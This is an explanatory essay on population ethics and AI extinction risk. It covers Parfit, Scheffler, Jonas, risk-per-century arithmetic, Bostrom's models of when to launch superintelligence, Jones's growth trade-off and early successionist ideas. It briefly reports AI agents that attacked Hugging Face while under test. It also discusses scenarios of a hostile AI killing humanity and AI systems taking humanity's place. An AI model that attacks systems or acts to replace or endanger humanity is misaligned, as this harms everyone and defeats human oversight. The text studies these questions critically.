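Even on the total view, Parfit's long-lived people might have chosen well. Eight billion people who each live for a thousand years have eight trillion years of life in total, the same as a steady population of eight billion over a thousand years of ordinary history. Assuming each year of life is equally good, their choice is worse only if ordinary history would have lasted more than a thousand years.

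The total view implies that a world of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a world of people with much better lives, if the first population were large enough. Few people accept this implication, which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. For example, ten billion people with a wellbeing of 80 each on some scale have a total of 800 billion, while a trillion people with a wellbeing of 1 each have a total of one trillion. The total view also gives couples a reason to have another happy child for that child's sake, which many people doubt. When Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans whether a happy person coming into existence makes the world better, the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the midpoint.

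Parfit eventually hoped to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion while still explaining why ending history would be a loss. He argued that being born can benefit someone even though never existing would not have been worse for them. On this view, people who are never born miss out on nothing, but an outcome in which they lived would still be better because it would benefit more people.

On a narrow person-affecting view, the thousand-year lives are unobjectionable, because the people who are never born don't exist to be worse off. Parfit thought this view deeply mistaken, though not obviously so. He relied largely on the non-identity problem. Anyone who thinks Clare should wait and have a healthier child accepts that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone. But Clare's case compares one possible child with another, so someone can think she should wait and still see no loss when there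 is no child at all.

Many people combine a person-affecting view with an exception for misery. They think a couple has no duty to have a child just because it would be happy, but a strong duty not to have a child whose life would consist of pain. Philosophers call this the asymmetry. If miserable lives count against a future and happy lives don't count in its favor, extinction would be better than a future with a trillion happy people and one miserable person. A defender of the asymmetry can reply that happiness may cancel out misery without being a reason to create people. A mostly happy future would then be acceptable, but no better than extinction.

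The philosopher John Broome raised a difficulty for the seemingly safer claim that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse, which he calls the intuition of neutrality. *On the survival of humanity* (Frick, 2017) also discusses this difficulty. It arises from comparing a world where Ann lives alone with a wellbeing of 10 to two others. In one, Ann has 10 and Bob has 1. In the other, Ann has 9 and Bob has 5.

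If Bob is going to exist anyway, it is better for Ann to have 9 and Bob 5 than for Ann to have 10 and Bob 1, because Bob gains four and Ann loses only one. Neutrality implies that adding Bob at 1 to a world where Ann lives alone with 10 does not make it worse. So the world where Ann has 9 and Bob has 5 is also no worse than the one where Ann lives alone. Yet Ann is worse off with 9, and Bob's existence was supposed to make no difference, so it should not offset her loss. Broome calls this kind of neutrality greedy because it can offset a loss to someone who exists. Applied to extinction, it would often give no answer to whether a future that makes living people worse off is better or worse than no future.

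### Losses to people who already exist

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns asks when extinction would be wrong, rather than how good the world would be without people. She uses contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Because people who never exist cannot reject anything, she concludes that causing or allowing extinction is wrong only because of its effects on people who do exist, such as early death or grief at having no descendants.

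If everyone freely chose a treatment that let them live a thousand years, no one would have grounds to object. But a woman who still wanted children would have grounds if the treatment sterilised her. Scanlon's theory covers only what people owe each other, so Finneron-Burns's conclusion leaves open whether an empty Earth would be a loss in some other way.

Some philosophers hold that extinction is bad only because of how it happens. On this view, extinction through war or a hostile AI system would be horrific, but extinction because everyone contentedly decided to stop having children would be harmless. This view gives little reason to worry less about AI, because preventing extinction would be worth a great deal even if only people alive now counted. Lowering the chance that AI kills everyone by one percentage point would prevent 80 million deaths among them on average.

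According to Samuel Scheffler, the end of humanity would harm living people even if it shortened nobody's life. In lectures given in 2012 and published as *Death and the Afterlife*, he imagined that everyone becomes infertile but lives as long as before. Scheffler expected most people to find this profoundly depressing. Someone looking for a cure for cancer or trying to build fairer institutions works largely for people who will live later, so that work would lose much of its point. Friendship, games and physical pleasures would keep their value. Scheffler concluded that in one specific sense, humanity's survival matters more to people than their own. In a passage quoted in Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, he writes that humanity's imminent disappearance would threaten people's ability to find anything else important far more than the prospect of their own deaths does. People already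 know they will die, and most of them still find plenty to care about.

Scheffler's claim fits a person-affecting view, because the people who lose something are alive. But it is partly a prediction about how people would feel, which nobody has been able to test, and people have adapted to other terrible news. The claim also applies less well to Parfit's thousand-year lives. A cancer researcher who lived that long could expect to see the cure used, so despair might not set in until the last century or two.

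Scheffler's argument gives little reason to care about people in the distant future. In the film *Annie Hall*, the young Alvy Singer stops doing his homework because the universe will end in billions of years, and audiences find this funny. If the end of humanity in a billion years doesn't make homework pointless, the argument probably covers only a limited number of generations. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books counts this as an advantage, because it limits what living people must sacrifice. But the argument then leaves out most of what Parfit thought humanity would lose. An AI system that killed everyone without warning would also leave nobody time to despair, though Scheffler could reply that their projects would have lost their point whether they knew it or not.

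### Humanity as something worth keeping

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who wrote about the ethics of technology, thought people had a duty to make sure that humanity continued. In his view, they do not owe this duty to possible children, who have no right to be born. He argued that human beings are the only creatures known to take moral responsibility for what they do, so morality would disappear from the world with them. He concluded that people must never act in a way that destroys the possibility of future human life.

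By Jonas's standard, the people who chose to live for a thousand years acted wrongly, even though they all agreed. The standard also supports Parfit's answer about the war without adding up anyone's happiness, because a war with 80 million survivors would leave humanity in existence. A few thousand people would satisfy the duty as well as ten billion would. It is less clear why the disappearance of morality would be bad in itself. Responsibility matters a great deal while there are people who need looking after, but a critic can ask who would need it once they were gone. (Animals would, although many of them might do better without people.)

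Frick contrasts two reasons to ensure humanity's long-term survival. One is that it would be good to maximise the number of happy lives. The other is that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable in itself and not only for what it produces. Someone who treasures a language wants people to go on speaking it, but doesn't need it to have as many speakers as possible. If humanity is valuable in a similar way, we have reason to sustain it but not to enlarge it. On this view, a couple would have no duty to have another happy child, but if everyone stopped having children, something valuable in itself would end.

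That combination matches what many people seem to believe. But if nobody wanted children, keeping humanity going would require some women to go through pregnancies they didn't want. Most people would probably let humanity end before they forced anyone to do that, so even those who think humanity has great value may not think its continuation overrides everything else.

It is also unclear what has to survive. According to the essay *‘Humanity’*, Frick raises this question at the end of his paper without settling it. The essay suggests that most people, when pressed, think of humanity as something like a corporate body, distinct from its members. A company can outlive everyone who founded it, so this view makes it easier to suppose that AI systems could carry humanity on, which a later section discusses.

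The philosopher Toby Handfield argues that the strongest reasons for prolonging the species are of the kind Scheffler gives, which come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. Impartial reasons may also support survival for a while, but Handfield is fairly confident that they will eventually favour hastening extinction. Some later generation could then be torn between its own attachments and what would be best overall.

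### If the future would be bad

Pessimists think that point may already have come. In their view, most lives contain so much suffering that it is wrong to have children. Parfit called this view fairly plausible for earlier centuries but replied that later people would be able to prevent most suffering. They might not choose to, since people today allow a lot of suffering that they could prevent.

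David Benatar argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if someone misses it. On this reasoning, never being born has an advantage and no drawback, so being born harms even someone whose life is delightful apart from one toothache. Benatar would prefer humanity to die out because people stop having children, and he doesn't conclude that anyone should kill people.

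Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, defend the hope that the future will be good. They ask whether spreading through space would do more good than harm, adding up the welfare of all sentient beings, including animals. They assume that nearly all future beings would live on other planets, where most of the room is.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz first imagine a future that resembles the present on a larger scale. Most people seem to find their lives worth living. But there are three or four farmed land animals and about 13 farmed fish for every person, and most farmed animals probably have bad lives. Insects and spiders outnumber people by at least a hundred million to one, and most of them die young. Whether this future is positive overall depends on how much the welfare of small animals counts. Brauner and Grosse-Holz found it positive when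 they weighted each animal by its number of neurons, but negative when they used the square root of that number.

The square root makes such a difference because it gives small brains far more weight. A person has about 86 billion neurons and a honeybee about one million, so one person counts as much as 86,000 bees by neuron count but only about 293 by the square root. Nobody knows which method is right, if either is, so this calculation cannot show that the future will be good.

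Brauner and Grosse-Holz have a better argument, based on what future people will want. People often try to make others happy, but they rarely make others suffer for its own sake. Future people will probably value some things we value and some we consider neutral, and they are very unlikely to value exactly what we think is bad. So if they can shape the world as they wish, they should produce more good than harm.

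Factory farming, which Brauner and Grosse-Holz discuss, is the obvious difficulty. People built factory farms to produce cheap meat, and did not care enough about the animals to prevent their suffering. A civilisation spread across the galaxy could cause suffering on a vast scale in the same way, without anyone wanting it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect concern for animals to grow and meat substitutes to become cheaper, but they acknowledge that meat consumption per person has risen for more than fifty years.

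Brauner and Grosse-Holz give little weight to the argument that humanity should survive so that wiser descendants can decide whether to continue. The worst futures would be controlled by indifferent or cruel people or machines, who would not choose to end them. A stronger argument for preventing extinction is that if an uncontrolled AI system killed everyone and then spread through space, it might cause more suffering than people would have. Even a pessimist about humanity's future therefore has reason to oppose extinction by AI. Overall, Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that efforts to prevent extinction range from neutral to extremely good on most views that judge actions by their consequences.

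### How much future there is to lose

If future lives do add value, their likely number matters. Schubert and colleagues quote Bostrom's conservative estimate that humanity has the potential for at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. A steady population of eight billion people who each live for eighty years amounts to ten billion lives a century, so reaching Bostrom's figure at that rate would take a hundred million years. His figure describes what could happen if humanity survived. An estimate of the expected loss from extinction must also account for the chance that humanity would die out later anyway.

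Suppose the risk of extinction is the same in every century, and call it *r*. The chance of surviving *k* centuries is (1 − *r*)ᵏ, so the expected number of completed centuries is

(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + … = (1 − *r*) / *r*.

Ord puts the total existential risk for the coming century at one in six. That figure includes catastrophes short of extinction, but it will do for an example. If the risk stayed at one in six, humanity could expect to complete five more centuries, or about 50 billion lives, a 200,000th of Bostrom's figure. (The New York Review of Books arrives at six centuries because its reviewer also counts the century in which the end comes.)

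Now suppose people eliminate this century's risk entirely but can do nothing about later centuries. They are certain to complete this century and can expect five more after it, so the expected total rises from five to six. The gain is exactly one century whatever the risk, as long as the risk is constant. At a risk of 1% a century, for example, the total rises from 99 to 100.

In 2022 Thorstad used a model of this kind to object to longtermism, the view that improving the distant future should be a leading moral priority. Longtermists often argue that preventing extinction has astronomical value because the future could be so long. But if the risk stays constant, making this century safe is worth no more than one century of human life, which is a lot but not astronomical. A high risk also doesn't strengthen the argument as much as it seems to, because people saved from one danger would probably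 soon die of another.

The usual reply is that the danger may be temporary. Ord thinks humanity entered an unusually dangerous period with the first atomic bombs in 1945 and could become much safer if it gets through. Suppose the risk is one in six this century and 0.1% in every later century. If humanity survives this century, it can expect to complete 999 more, for a total of 1,000. Without any action, the expected total is five-sixths of 1,000, or about 833. Eliminating this century's risk raises it to 1,000, a gain of about 167 centuries.

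| Risk per century | Expected centuries if nothing changes | If people eliminate this century's risk | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in six, always | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| One in six for 20 centuries, then 0.1% | 31 | 37 | 6 |
| One in six for 10 centuries, then 0.1% | 166 | 199 | 33 |
| One in six for this century only, then 0.1% | 833 | 1,000 | 167 |

So the longtermist argument depends on the risk falling far and soon. Ord is right that humanity cannot survive for long at a risk of one in six, but the danger could end in extinction rather than safety. People who expect the risk to fall usually point to settlements on other planets, wiser institutions or aligned AI. Settlements on other planets would protect people better against an asteroid than against a hostile AI system that could follow them. Wiser institutions would have to keep up with new weapons. An aligned superintelligence might lower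 the risk permanently, which would make this century far more important than later ones, but it might also entrench whoever controlled it. Thorstad doubts that any of these arguments is strong enough.

However, longtermists don't need to be sure that the danger is temporary. If the risk has a one-in-ten chance of falling to 0.1% per century after this one, and otherwise stays at one in six, eliminating this century's risk adds about 17.6 centuries on average. If the chance is one in a thousand, the gain is about 1.2 centuries. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how likely a lasting fall in risk is, and whether a small chance of an enormous future should guide decisions.

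Lowering the risk permanently would be worth much more than making one century safe. A review in The New York Review of Books calculates that halving the risk forever would double the expected future from six centuries to twelve. If only natural risks remained, which Ord puts at no more than one in 10,000 per century, the expected future would be about 10,000 centuries. The reviewer finds this alarming because the safer humanity becomes, the longer its future is likely to be and the more it seems worth sacrificing to protect that future, until people spend everything on safety. But few policies adopted today could lower the risk for thousands of years, and the world is nowhere near spending too much. The same review reports that humanity spends less than a thousandth of one percent of its income on preventing technological self-destruction, which is less than a hundredth of what it spends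 on ice cream.

Few people outside philosophy seem to reason this way. Coleman and colleagues trained some American participants for 10 to 15 minutes to multiply the chance of an event by its consequences, then told them to apply the method to extinction. The trained participants gave extinction no higher priority than untrained participants did.

A good policy might lower this century's risk by one percentage point, though nobody can eliminate it entirely. That would save 80 million living people on average. If the risk stays at one in six per century afterwards, the policy would also add about six years of human history and 600 million lives. If the risk falls to 0.1% per century, the policy would add ten centuries and about 100 billion lives. On the total view, most of the benefit goes to future people even on Thorstad's assumptions. Someone who thinks that people who are never born lose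 nothing would count little more than the 80 million.

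## Building AI sooner or later: what the models count

Superintelligence might cure ageing, so delaying it could lead to deaths it would have prevented. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Launching an unsafe system could also kill people, on average 80 million for each percentage point of extinction risk. Suppose that only people alive now count, and that superintelligence would have saved everyone who died during the delay. Then a year's delay prevents more deaths than it causes if the delay lowers extinction risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points. If people not yet born also count, a much smaller reduction could justify the delay.

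In 2003, Bostrom counted everyone who might ever live and concluded that safety matters far more than speed. When he counted only existing people in 2026, he found that it is often best to launch AI within a few years, even at a high risk of extinction.

### Lives lost to delay

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. The supercluster has roughly 10¹³ stars. If each star supported ten billion people, 10²³ people could live there at once. Assuming a life lasts about a century, every second of delay in settling the supercluster means more than ten trillion fewer lives.

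Minds that run on computers would raise the figure. Bostrom used other writers' estimate that the energy of one star could power 10⁴² operations per second, and he assumed that a human brain needs at most 10¹⁷. At those rates, one star could support 10²⁵ minds and the supercluster 10³⁸, so about 10²⁹ lives would be lost per second of delay.

Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, even though numbers like these seem to favour building advanced technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, and any realistic delay in settling them would last decades at most. If the future lasts a billion years, starting ten million years late loses 1% of it, which is the same average loss as adding one percentage point to the risk of extinction. So someone who adds up the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives should accept a delay of more than ten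 million years to lower the risk by one percentage point. This assumes that humanity would last that long after surviving the danger, which Thorstad doubts.

The same paper considers someone who cares only about existing people. If none of them will live to see the stars settled, each would lose about 40 years of life to extinction, which Bostrom compared to the harm from poverty and disease. But he thought it unwise to assume less than a 1% chance that some of them will live that long. Since they could gain so much, someone with this view should want technology to arrive before they die of old age, but must weigh speed against the risk that the technology kills them.

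### A gamble for people alive now

The 2026 paper works out that last case in detail. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient might die during surgery, but will die fairly soon without it.

He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, they could expect to live for around 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that launching it kills everyone at once. Launching gives people an average of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, and never launching gives them 40. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if

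*x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If it also made each year of life twice as good, the limit would be 67%.

A 97% limit means accepting a 97% chance of dying today for a 3% chance of living until about the year 3400. Most people would surely refuse. One reason is that the first extra decades of life seem to matter more than the last. Few people would bet their remaining years on a coin flip that might double them, even though their life expectancy would stay the same.

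Bostrom allows for this with a function from health economics, in which the value of *y* years of life grows in proportion to *y* to the power 0.74. Someone with these preferences would want at least a 60% chance of winning before betting their remaining years to double them. However, in a choice between exactly 40 years and a gamble on exactly 1,400, the highest acceptable risk of losing falls only from 97% to 93%, because the possible gain is so large.

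### How long to wait

Never launching is a poor alternative to compare with, because people could also launch later, when researchers have made the system safer. In Bostrom's timing model, the initial risk is *p*₀ and falls by the same percentage every year, at a continuous rate *r*. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ = 1/40 before launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. If the launch comes after *t* years, people alive today can expect to live for

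*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)) / *m*₁

more years. The first part is the time they live before the launch. The second multiplies their chance of still being alive by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years that would follow. *E*(*t*) is highest when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

At that point, the gain from another year of safety work no longer outweighs the deaths during that year. If the risk starts below that level, the best choice is to launch immediately. The table gives results from the formula.

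| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
| 5% | 32% | None | 9 years | 18 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only if the risk starts high and falls at a moderate pace. If safety work goes very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it goes very slowly, waiting lowers the risk too little to justify the delay. In the top row, launching at once is the best choice even though the chance of killing everyone is 50%.

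Fewer people would die during a short delay than the model implies. Its death rate of one in 40 would mean 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the actual 62 million. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, using the real death rate in the formula lengthens the best delay from about 9 years to about 20. That is too long, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. But the best delay on Bostrom's own assumptions about life after the launch is probably still well over nine years.

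Some people care less about a year of life the further off it is. A discount rate of 3% a year makes distant centuries count for little, so in the same example the wait grows from 9.4 to 11.3 years. The effect reverses if superintelligence makes life much better, because impatient people then want the better life to start soon. If life after the launch is twice as good, discounting shortens the wait from 9.2 to 6.7 years. Adding the function for cautious people lengthens the wait again, to about 8.5 years.

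#### A pause at the end

Bostrom's more elaborate models separate the time until superintelligence is ready from any pause before people use it widely. He assumes that safety work speeds up once researchers have the finished system, because they can test it and get its help. In his models, progress is very fast for some weeks or months, stays fast for about a year, then slows down. He sums up the results as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many scenarios the best plan is to pause for between a few months and a few years once the system is ready, and it can even be worth hurrying beforehand to reach the period of fast progress sooner.

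He also models safety tests that a dangerous system is more likely to fail. The best plan then depends on the results, with an early launch if the system keeps passing and a longer pause if it keeps failing.

The advice to hurry first and pause later depends on the assumed burst of safety progress and on someone being able to stop at the right moment. Bostrom acknowledges that the leading developers are only months apart, so a company that pauses alone might soon lose its lead. He also warns that a government ban could drive the work underground or become permanent. An almost finished system might also be dangerous to study, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were being tested at the time.

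Medical progress could greatly reduce the number of people who die during a longer wait for AI. If people became confident that treatments available within five years would slow age-related decline by 90%, most people alive today could expect to survive another 50 years. Bostrom estimates that about as many people would then die during a 50-year wait as would die during a wait of less than ten years now. Critics object that he treats this as a side case instead of estimating how likely it is. Its likelihood matters because the 97% limit rests on the assumption that people have no other way to live much longer.

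#### What about the grandchildren?

People also differ in how much they would gain from an early launch. Those who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and may not survive a delay. Bostrom notes that giving extra weight to the worst off therefore tends to favour an earlier launch.

An old woman might still prefer to wait for the sake of her grandchildren, who have most of their lives ahead of them. Bostrom replies that her grandchildren may want superintelligence sooner for her sake, so such preferences might roughly cancel out. This is reasonable if the grandchildren are already alive, but a grandchild who might be born in 2040 cannot want anything for her now and is not counted. Bostrom mentions in a footnote that people may care about possible future generations, but he leaves this out of his models.

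### Adding people not yet born

Bostrom left the impersonal analysis for later work. The following example is not his, and its numbers are only illustrative, but it shows how much his first rule depends on leaving out future people.

Let *V* be the value of future generations, in years of life per person now alive. If the population stays at today's size, *V* is simply the number of years' worth of life that future people would have between them for each of us. Let *s* be the chance that humanity lasts long enough to have this future without superintelligence. Assume that a successful launch makes the future certain and that a failed one destroys it. Launching now is then worth (1 − *x*)(1,400 + *V*), while never launching is worth 40 + *sV*. So launching now is better than never launching if

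*x* < 1 − (40 + *sV*) / (1,400 + *V*).

When *V* is zero, this is Bostrom's rule. The table gives the highest acceptable risk for larger futures.

| Value of future generations (*V*) | *s* = 50% | *s* = 90% | *s* = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| 1,400 | 74% | 54% | 49% |
| 14,000 | 54% | 18% | 10% |
| 140,000 | 50% | 11% | 2% |
| No limit | 50% | 10% | 1% |

A *V* of 14,000 represents a future slightly longer than the time since people began farming, and far shorter than the hundred million years in Bostrom's conservative estimate. Yet with *s* at 90%, it lowers the acceptable risk from 97% to 18%. As *V* grows, the acceptable risk approaches 1 − *s*, the chance that humanity would fail to last without superintelligence, and the extra centuries of life for people alive today hardly affect it.

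Someone who gives future people some weight, but less than existing people, can use a smaller *V*. Giving them a tenth of the weight would reduce 14,000 to 1,400 and raise the limit from 18% to 54%. Someone who thinks the future would contain more suffering than happiness would make *V* negative, and extinction would then rank above a long future under the rule.

The example also assumes that future lives are equally good with or without superintelligence. If superintelligence made them twice as good, the limit for a very large *V* and an *s* of 90% would be 55% instead of 10%. This seems to restore much of the case for taking the gamble only because the example leaves out the option to wait. A safer launch fifty years later would give nearly all future people the same benefits.

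Suppose, then, that only humanity's survival matters, that the risk from launching starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, and that other dangers bring a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. Humanity's chance of surviving both is highest if people wait about 38 years, until the risk from launching is just under 1%. In Bostrom's model for existing people, with the same starting risk and rate of progress, the best time to launch is after about nine years, when the risk is 19%. Around half the people alive today would probably die of other causes during the 38-year wait.

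Existing people need not lose that much in a compromise. In Bostrom's model, their life expectancy in the same case is about 910 years if they launch at the best time for themselves. If they gave up a tenth of that for later generations, they could wait about 20 years instead of nine, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to 6%. So the recommendation to launch at high risk depends on giving future people almost no weight.

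### Objections and replies

Bostrom notes that the risk in his formula can stand for either the chance that everyone dies or the expected share of people who die. Critics have used this against him. If an offer would kill 97% of people for certain and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years, average remaining life expectancy would be 42 years, slightly more than the current 40. The simplest model therefore favours accepting the offer, though nearly everyone would find it monstrous.

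If 97% of people died under the offer, about 240 million would survive and could have children, whereas a failed launch would leave nobody. So anyone who cares even a little about future generations, and is otherwise indifferent between the offer and the gamble, should prefer the monstrous offer. The same comparison applies to Bostrom's later models, where the acceptable risks are lower.

Bostrom has replied that he never meant the 97% figure as an acceptable level of risk. It shows only when launching would raise life expectancy, and his later models add other considerations. He also thinks that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, and that the offer would leave people with extremely unequal lives. The inequality is a real difference, since everyone shares the same fate in the gamble. The other reply is less convincing, because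 people who knowingly launch a system that might kill everyone are doing more than allowing technology to progress.

Another objection is that models measuring only the length and quality of existing people's lives leave out some of what those people want. Many want their families to continue, or humanity to have a future, even if they will not live to see it. Such models therefore do not fully represent existing people either, which is a problem even for someone who thinks the unborn have no claims of their own.

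Bostrom replies that this belongs in the separate analysis he set aside. He does not endorse the narrow view as right overall, but says it might be one part of a more complete ethics. He adds that governments act more as if they cared about current citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. That is probably true, but governments also plan for nuclear waste that will outlast everyone alive, and few politicians would call universal infertility harmless. People can care less about future generations than about themselves and still refuse to risk the whole future to live longer.

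In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should at least consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent. Bostrom could answer that a calculation can inform a decision without settling who should make it. He writes in the paper that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

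Häggström regards such disclaimers as a way to avoid responsibility, because a reader could easily take the paper as an argument for speed. He has a point about the presentation. The paper explains that it considers only existing people, but its conclusion calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that this assumes nobody else counts. The omission matters because an operation on one patient does not put future generations at risk.

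There is also a problem with letting each generation apply the rule to itself. Earlier generations would have had the same reason to gamble if someone had offered them a chance of living for centuries. If ten generations in a row had accepted a 19% risk of extinction, humanity would have had only a 12% chance of surviving them all. Each generation might have gained on average, while making it very unlikely that later ones existed. (In reality, a successful gamble would presumably have changed what the next generation needed to do.)

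### A utilitarian case against delay

Even someone who counts every future life equally can object to delaying AI. An asteroid that destroyed all complex life would leave the future empty, but AI systems that killed humanity might build a civilisation of their own. If these systems were conscious and lived well, their lives would count on a utilitarian view, and excluding them because they are not human would be bias towards one's own species. On this argument, human extinction would still be a disaster for the people killed, but not necessarily for the long-term future.

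The decision would then depend mainly on the effects on people alive today, who would benefit from medical advances if AI came soon. Someone who thought AI would more likely than not cause extinction would still want to delay it, while someone who put the risk below about 15% might reasonably want it sooner.

This is a fair challenge to anyone who values the long-term future only for the total wellbeing it contains, but it requires considerable confidence that the AI successors would live well. They might not be conscious, or they might pursue goals that produce nothing of value. The usual reply is that nobody knows whether an AI civilisation would be better or worse than a human one, so people should not assume it would be worse.

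But uncertainty alone does not make the two futures equally valuable. Suppose, in the example above, that a future run by AI systems after a failed launch would be worth half as much as the human future. With *s* at 90% and a very large *V*, the acceptable risk would rise only from 10% to 20%. It would reach 100% only if the AI future were worth at least 90% as much as the human one. People who might create such successors would also have a reason to wait until they understood them better, since a century's delay would matter little to a civilisation that lasted for millions of years.

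### Growth against extinction

The benefit Bostrom considers is a longer life. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) asks what risk would be worth taking for higher living standards. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption per person by 10% for every year people use it, but each year of use brings a 1% chance of extinction. People decide how long to run it, and if they survive, they keep their higher consumption forever.

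Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times average yearly consumption. A 1% risk of losing it therefore costs 6% of a year's consumption, less than the 10% that people gain by running AI for another year. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should stop running AI when a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption, because the 1% risk then costs 10%, as much as they gain.

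How soon this happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. Economists often measure this with the coefficient of relative risk aversion. When it is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, however rich people already are. When it is 2 or more, wellbeing has a ceiling, no matter how much wealth grows.

| Risk aversion | Years of running AI | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
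|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, people should stop at once in all three cases, because a year of AI would then bring a loss worth 12% of a year's consumption and a gain of only 10%. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off, so the table mainly shows how sensitive the answer is to the assumed risk. It also suggests why rich and poor people might disagree, since someone who cannot afford enough food has much more to gain from growth than someone who already lives comfortably.

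Jones's model includes future people, unlike Bostrom's 2026 models. It assumes a steady population that lasts forever unless AI destroys it. The size of that population doesn't affect the answer, because everyone in it would gain from growth and lose from extinction, so both totals rise in proportion to the number of people. In Bostrom's models, the extra centuries of life go to people alive today, so adding future people mostly adds to what a failed launch would destroy.

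The alternative to running AI therefore matters a great deal. Jones's simple model compares running AI with stopping it, so future people without AI stay at today's living standards forever. If people could instead pause AI and resume when it was safer, future generations could still become rich, and a large future population would strengthen the case for pausing.

Jones also finds that longer lives can justify much larger risks than higher consumption can. A tenth car adds little to a rich person's life, but another healthy decade may still add a great deal. An AI that only made people richer would therefore not be worth much risk if risk aversion is 2 or more, while one that cured fatal diseases might be. This agrees with Bostrom's result and means that the case for a high-risk launch depends much more on medical benefits than on economic ones.

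### Does fear of extinction make people more careful?

Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that taking extinction seriously may lead people to spend less on preventing it. A person who might not live to enjoy a future benefit has reason to prefer a smaller one now, and the risk of extinction gives everyone this reason.

The model has two yearly risks, the chance *m* that an individual dies and the chance *M* that humanity goes extinct. Someone who cares only about himself multiplies the value of a benefit by (1 − *M*)(1 − *m*) for each year he has to wait. Parents who care equally about their descendants can ignore much of *m*, because their children may enjoy benefits they don't live to see. If the family stays the same size, they multiply only by (1 − *M*), since extinction would kill their descendants too.

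For example, with an annual death rate of 2% and an annual extinction risk of 1%, a benefit 30 years away is worth 40% of its full value to the selfish person and 74% to the parents. If they come to believe that the extinction risk is 3%, those figures fall to 22% and 40%. Both then have less reason to pay for anything that helps only in the distant future, including a slow programme of safety research. This effect depends on the risk they believe in, which may be far from the real one.

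Growiec and Prettner allow one exception. If people trust that a measure, such as a pause in dangerous AI work, will lower the risk, they can support it and become more patient again. This exception is broad. Their model shows how people should value future consumption when the extinction risk is fixed, but people in it cannot spend money to reduce that risk. A measure that works within a year or two would save the people who pay for it, so even a selfish person would have more reason to support it as the danger grew. The paradox is most serious for safety work that takes decades and for measures that people don't believe will succeed.

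## Futures in which AI systems take humanity's place

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI systems to take humanity's place. In a mild version, AI systems would make the important decisions while people went on living and having children. In the version that worries critics most, no people would be left. The idea is much older than today's AI companies, and its early supporters hoped to join the machines rather than be replaced by them.

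### From mind children to worthy successors

The roboticist Hans Moravec thought of intelligent machines as humanity's "mind children". In *Mind Children* (1988), as quoted in an online collection, he forecast a human race "swept away by the tide of cultural change, usurped by its own artificial progeny". Human culture could once be stored only in human brains, but books and computers now hold much of it. Moravec argued that once machines can maintain, copy and improve themselves, culture will pass from one generation of machines to the next without needing people.

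In *After Life*, Moravec (1989) also estimated when this might become possible. The retina sends about a million results to the brain ten times a second, and a computer needs at least 100 instructions to produce each one, so matching the retina takes at least a billion instructions a second. Moravec multiplied this by 10,000 to cover the whole brain, which gives ten trillion. Since computing power was getting a thousand times cheaper every twenty years, he expected personal computers to match the brain by about 2030. He was roughly right about the hardware, as ordinary graphics cards now exceed ten trillion operations a second. But the calculation concerns only speed, so it cannot show whether such a machine would feel anything.

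Moravec thought a long life would lose much of its point if people spent it listening to machines explain their discoveries in baby talk, so he looked for ways to move human minds into computers.

In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994), Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, expected the difference between people and machines to disappear. He imagined people replacing worn-out organs and then parts of their brains until they had turned themselves into machines. He therefore saw little sense in asking whether "they" would replace "us". He concluded that robots would inherit the Earth, but that they would be our children. This conclusion is easier to accept if people gradually replace their own neurons with faster parts than if a company trains a separate system without asking them.

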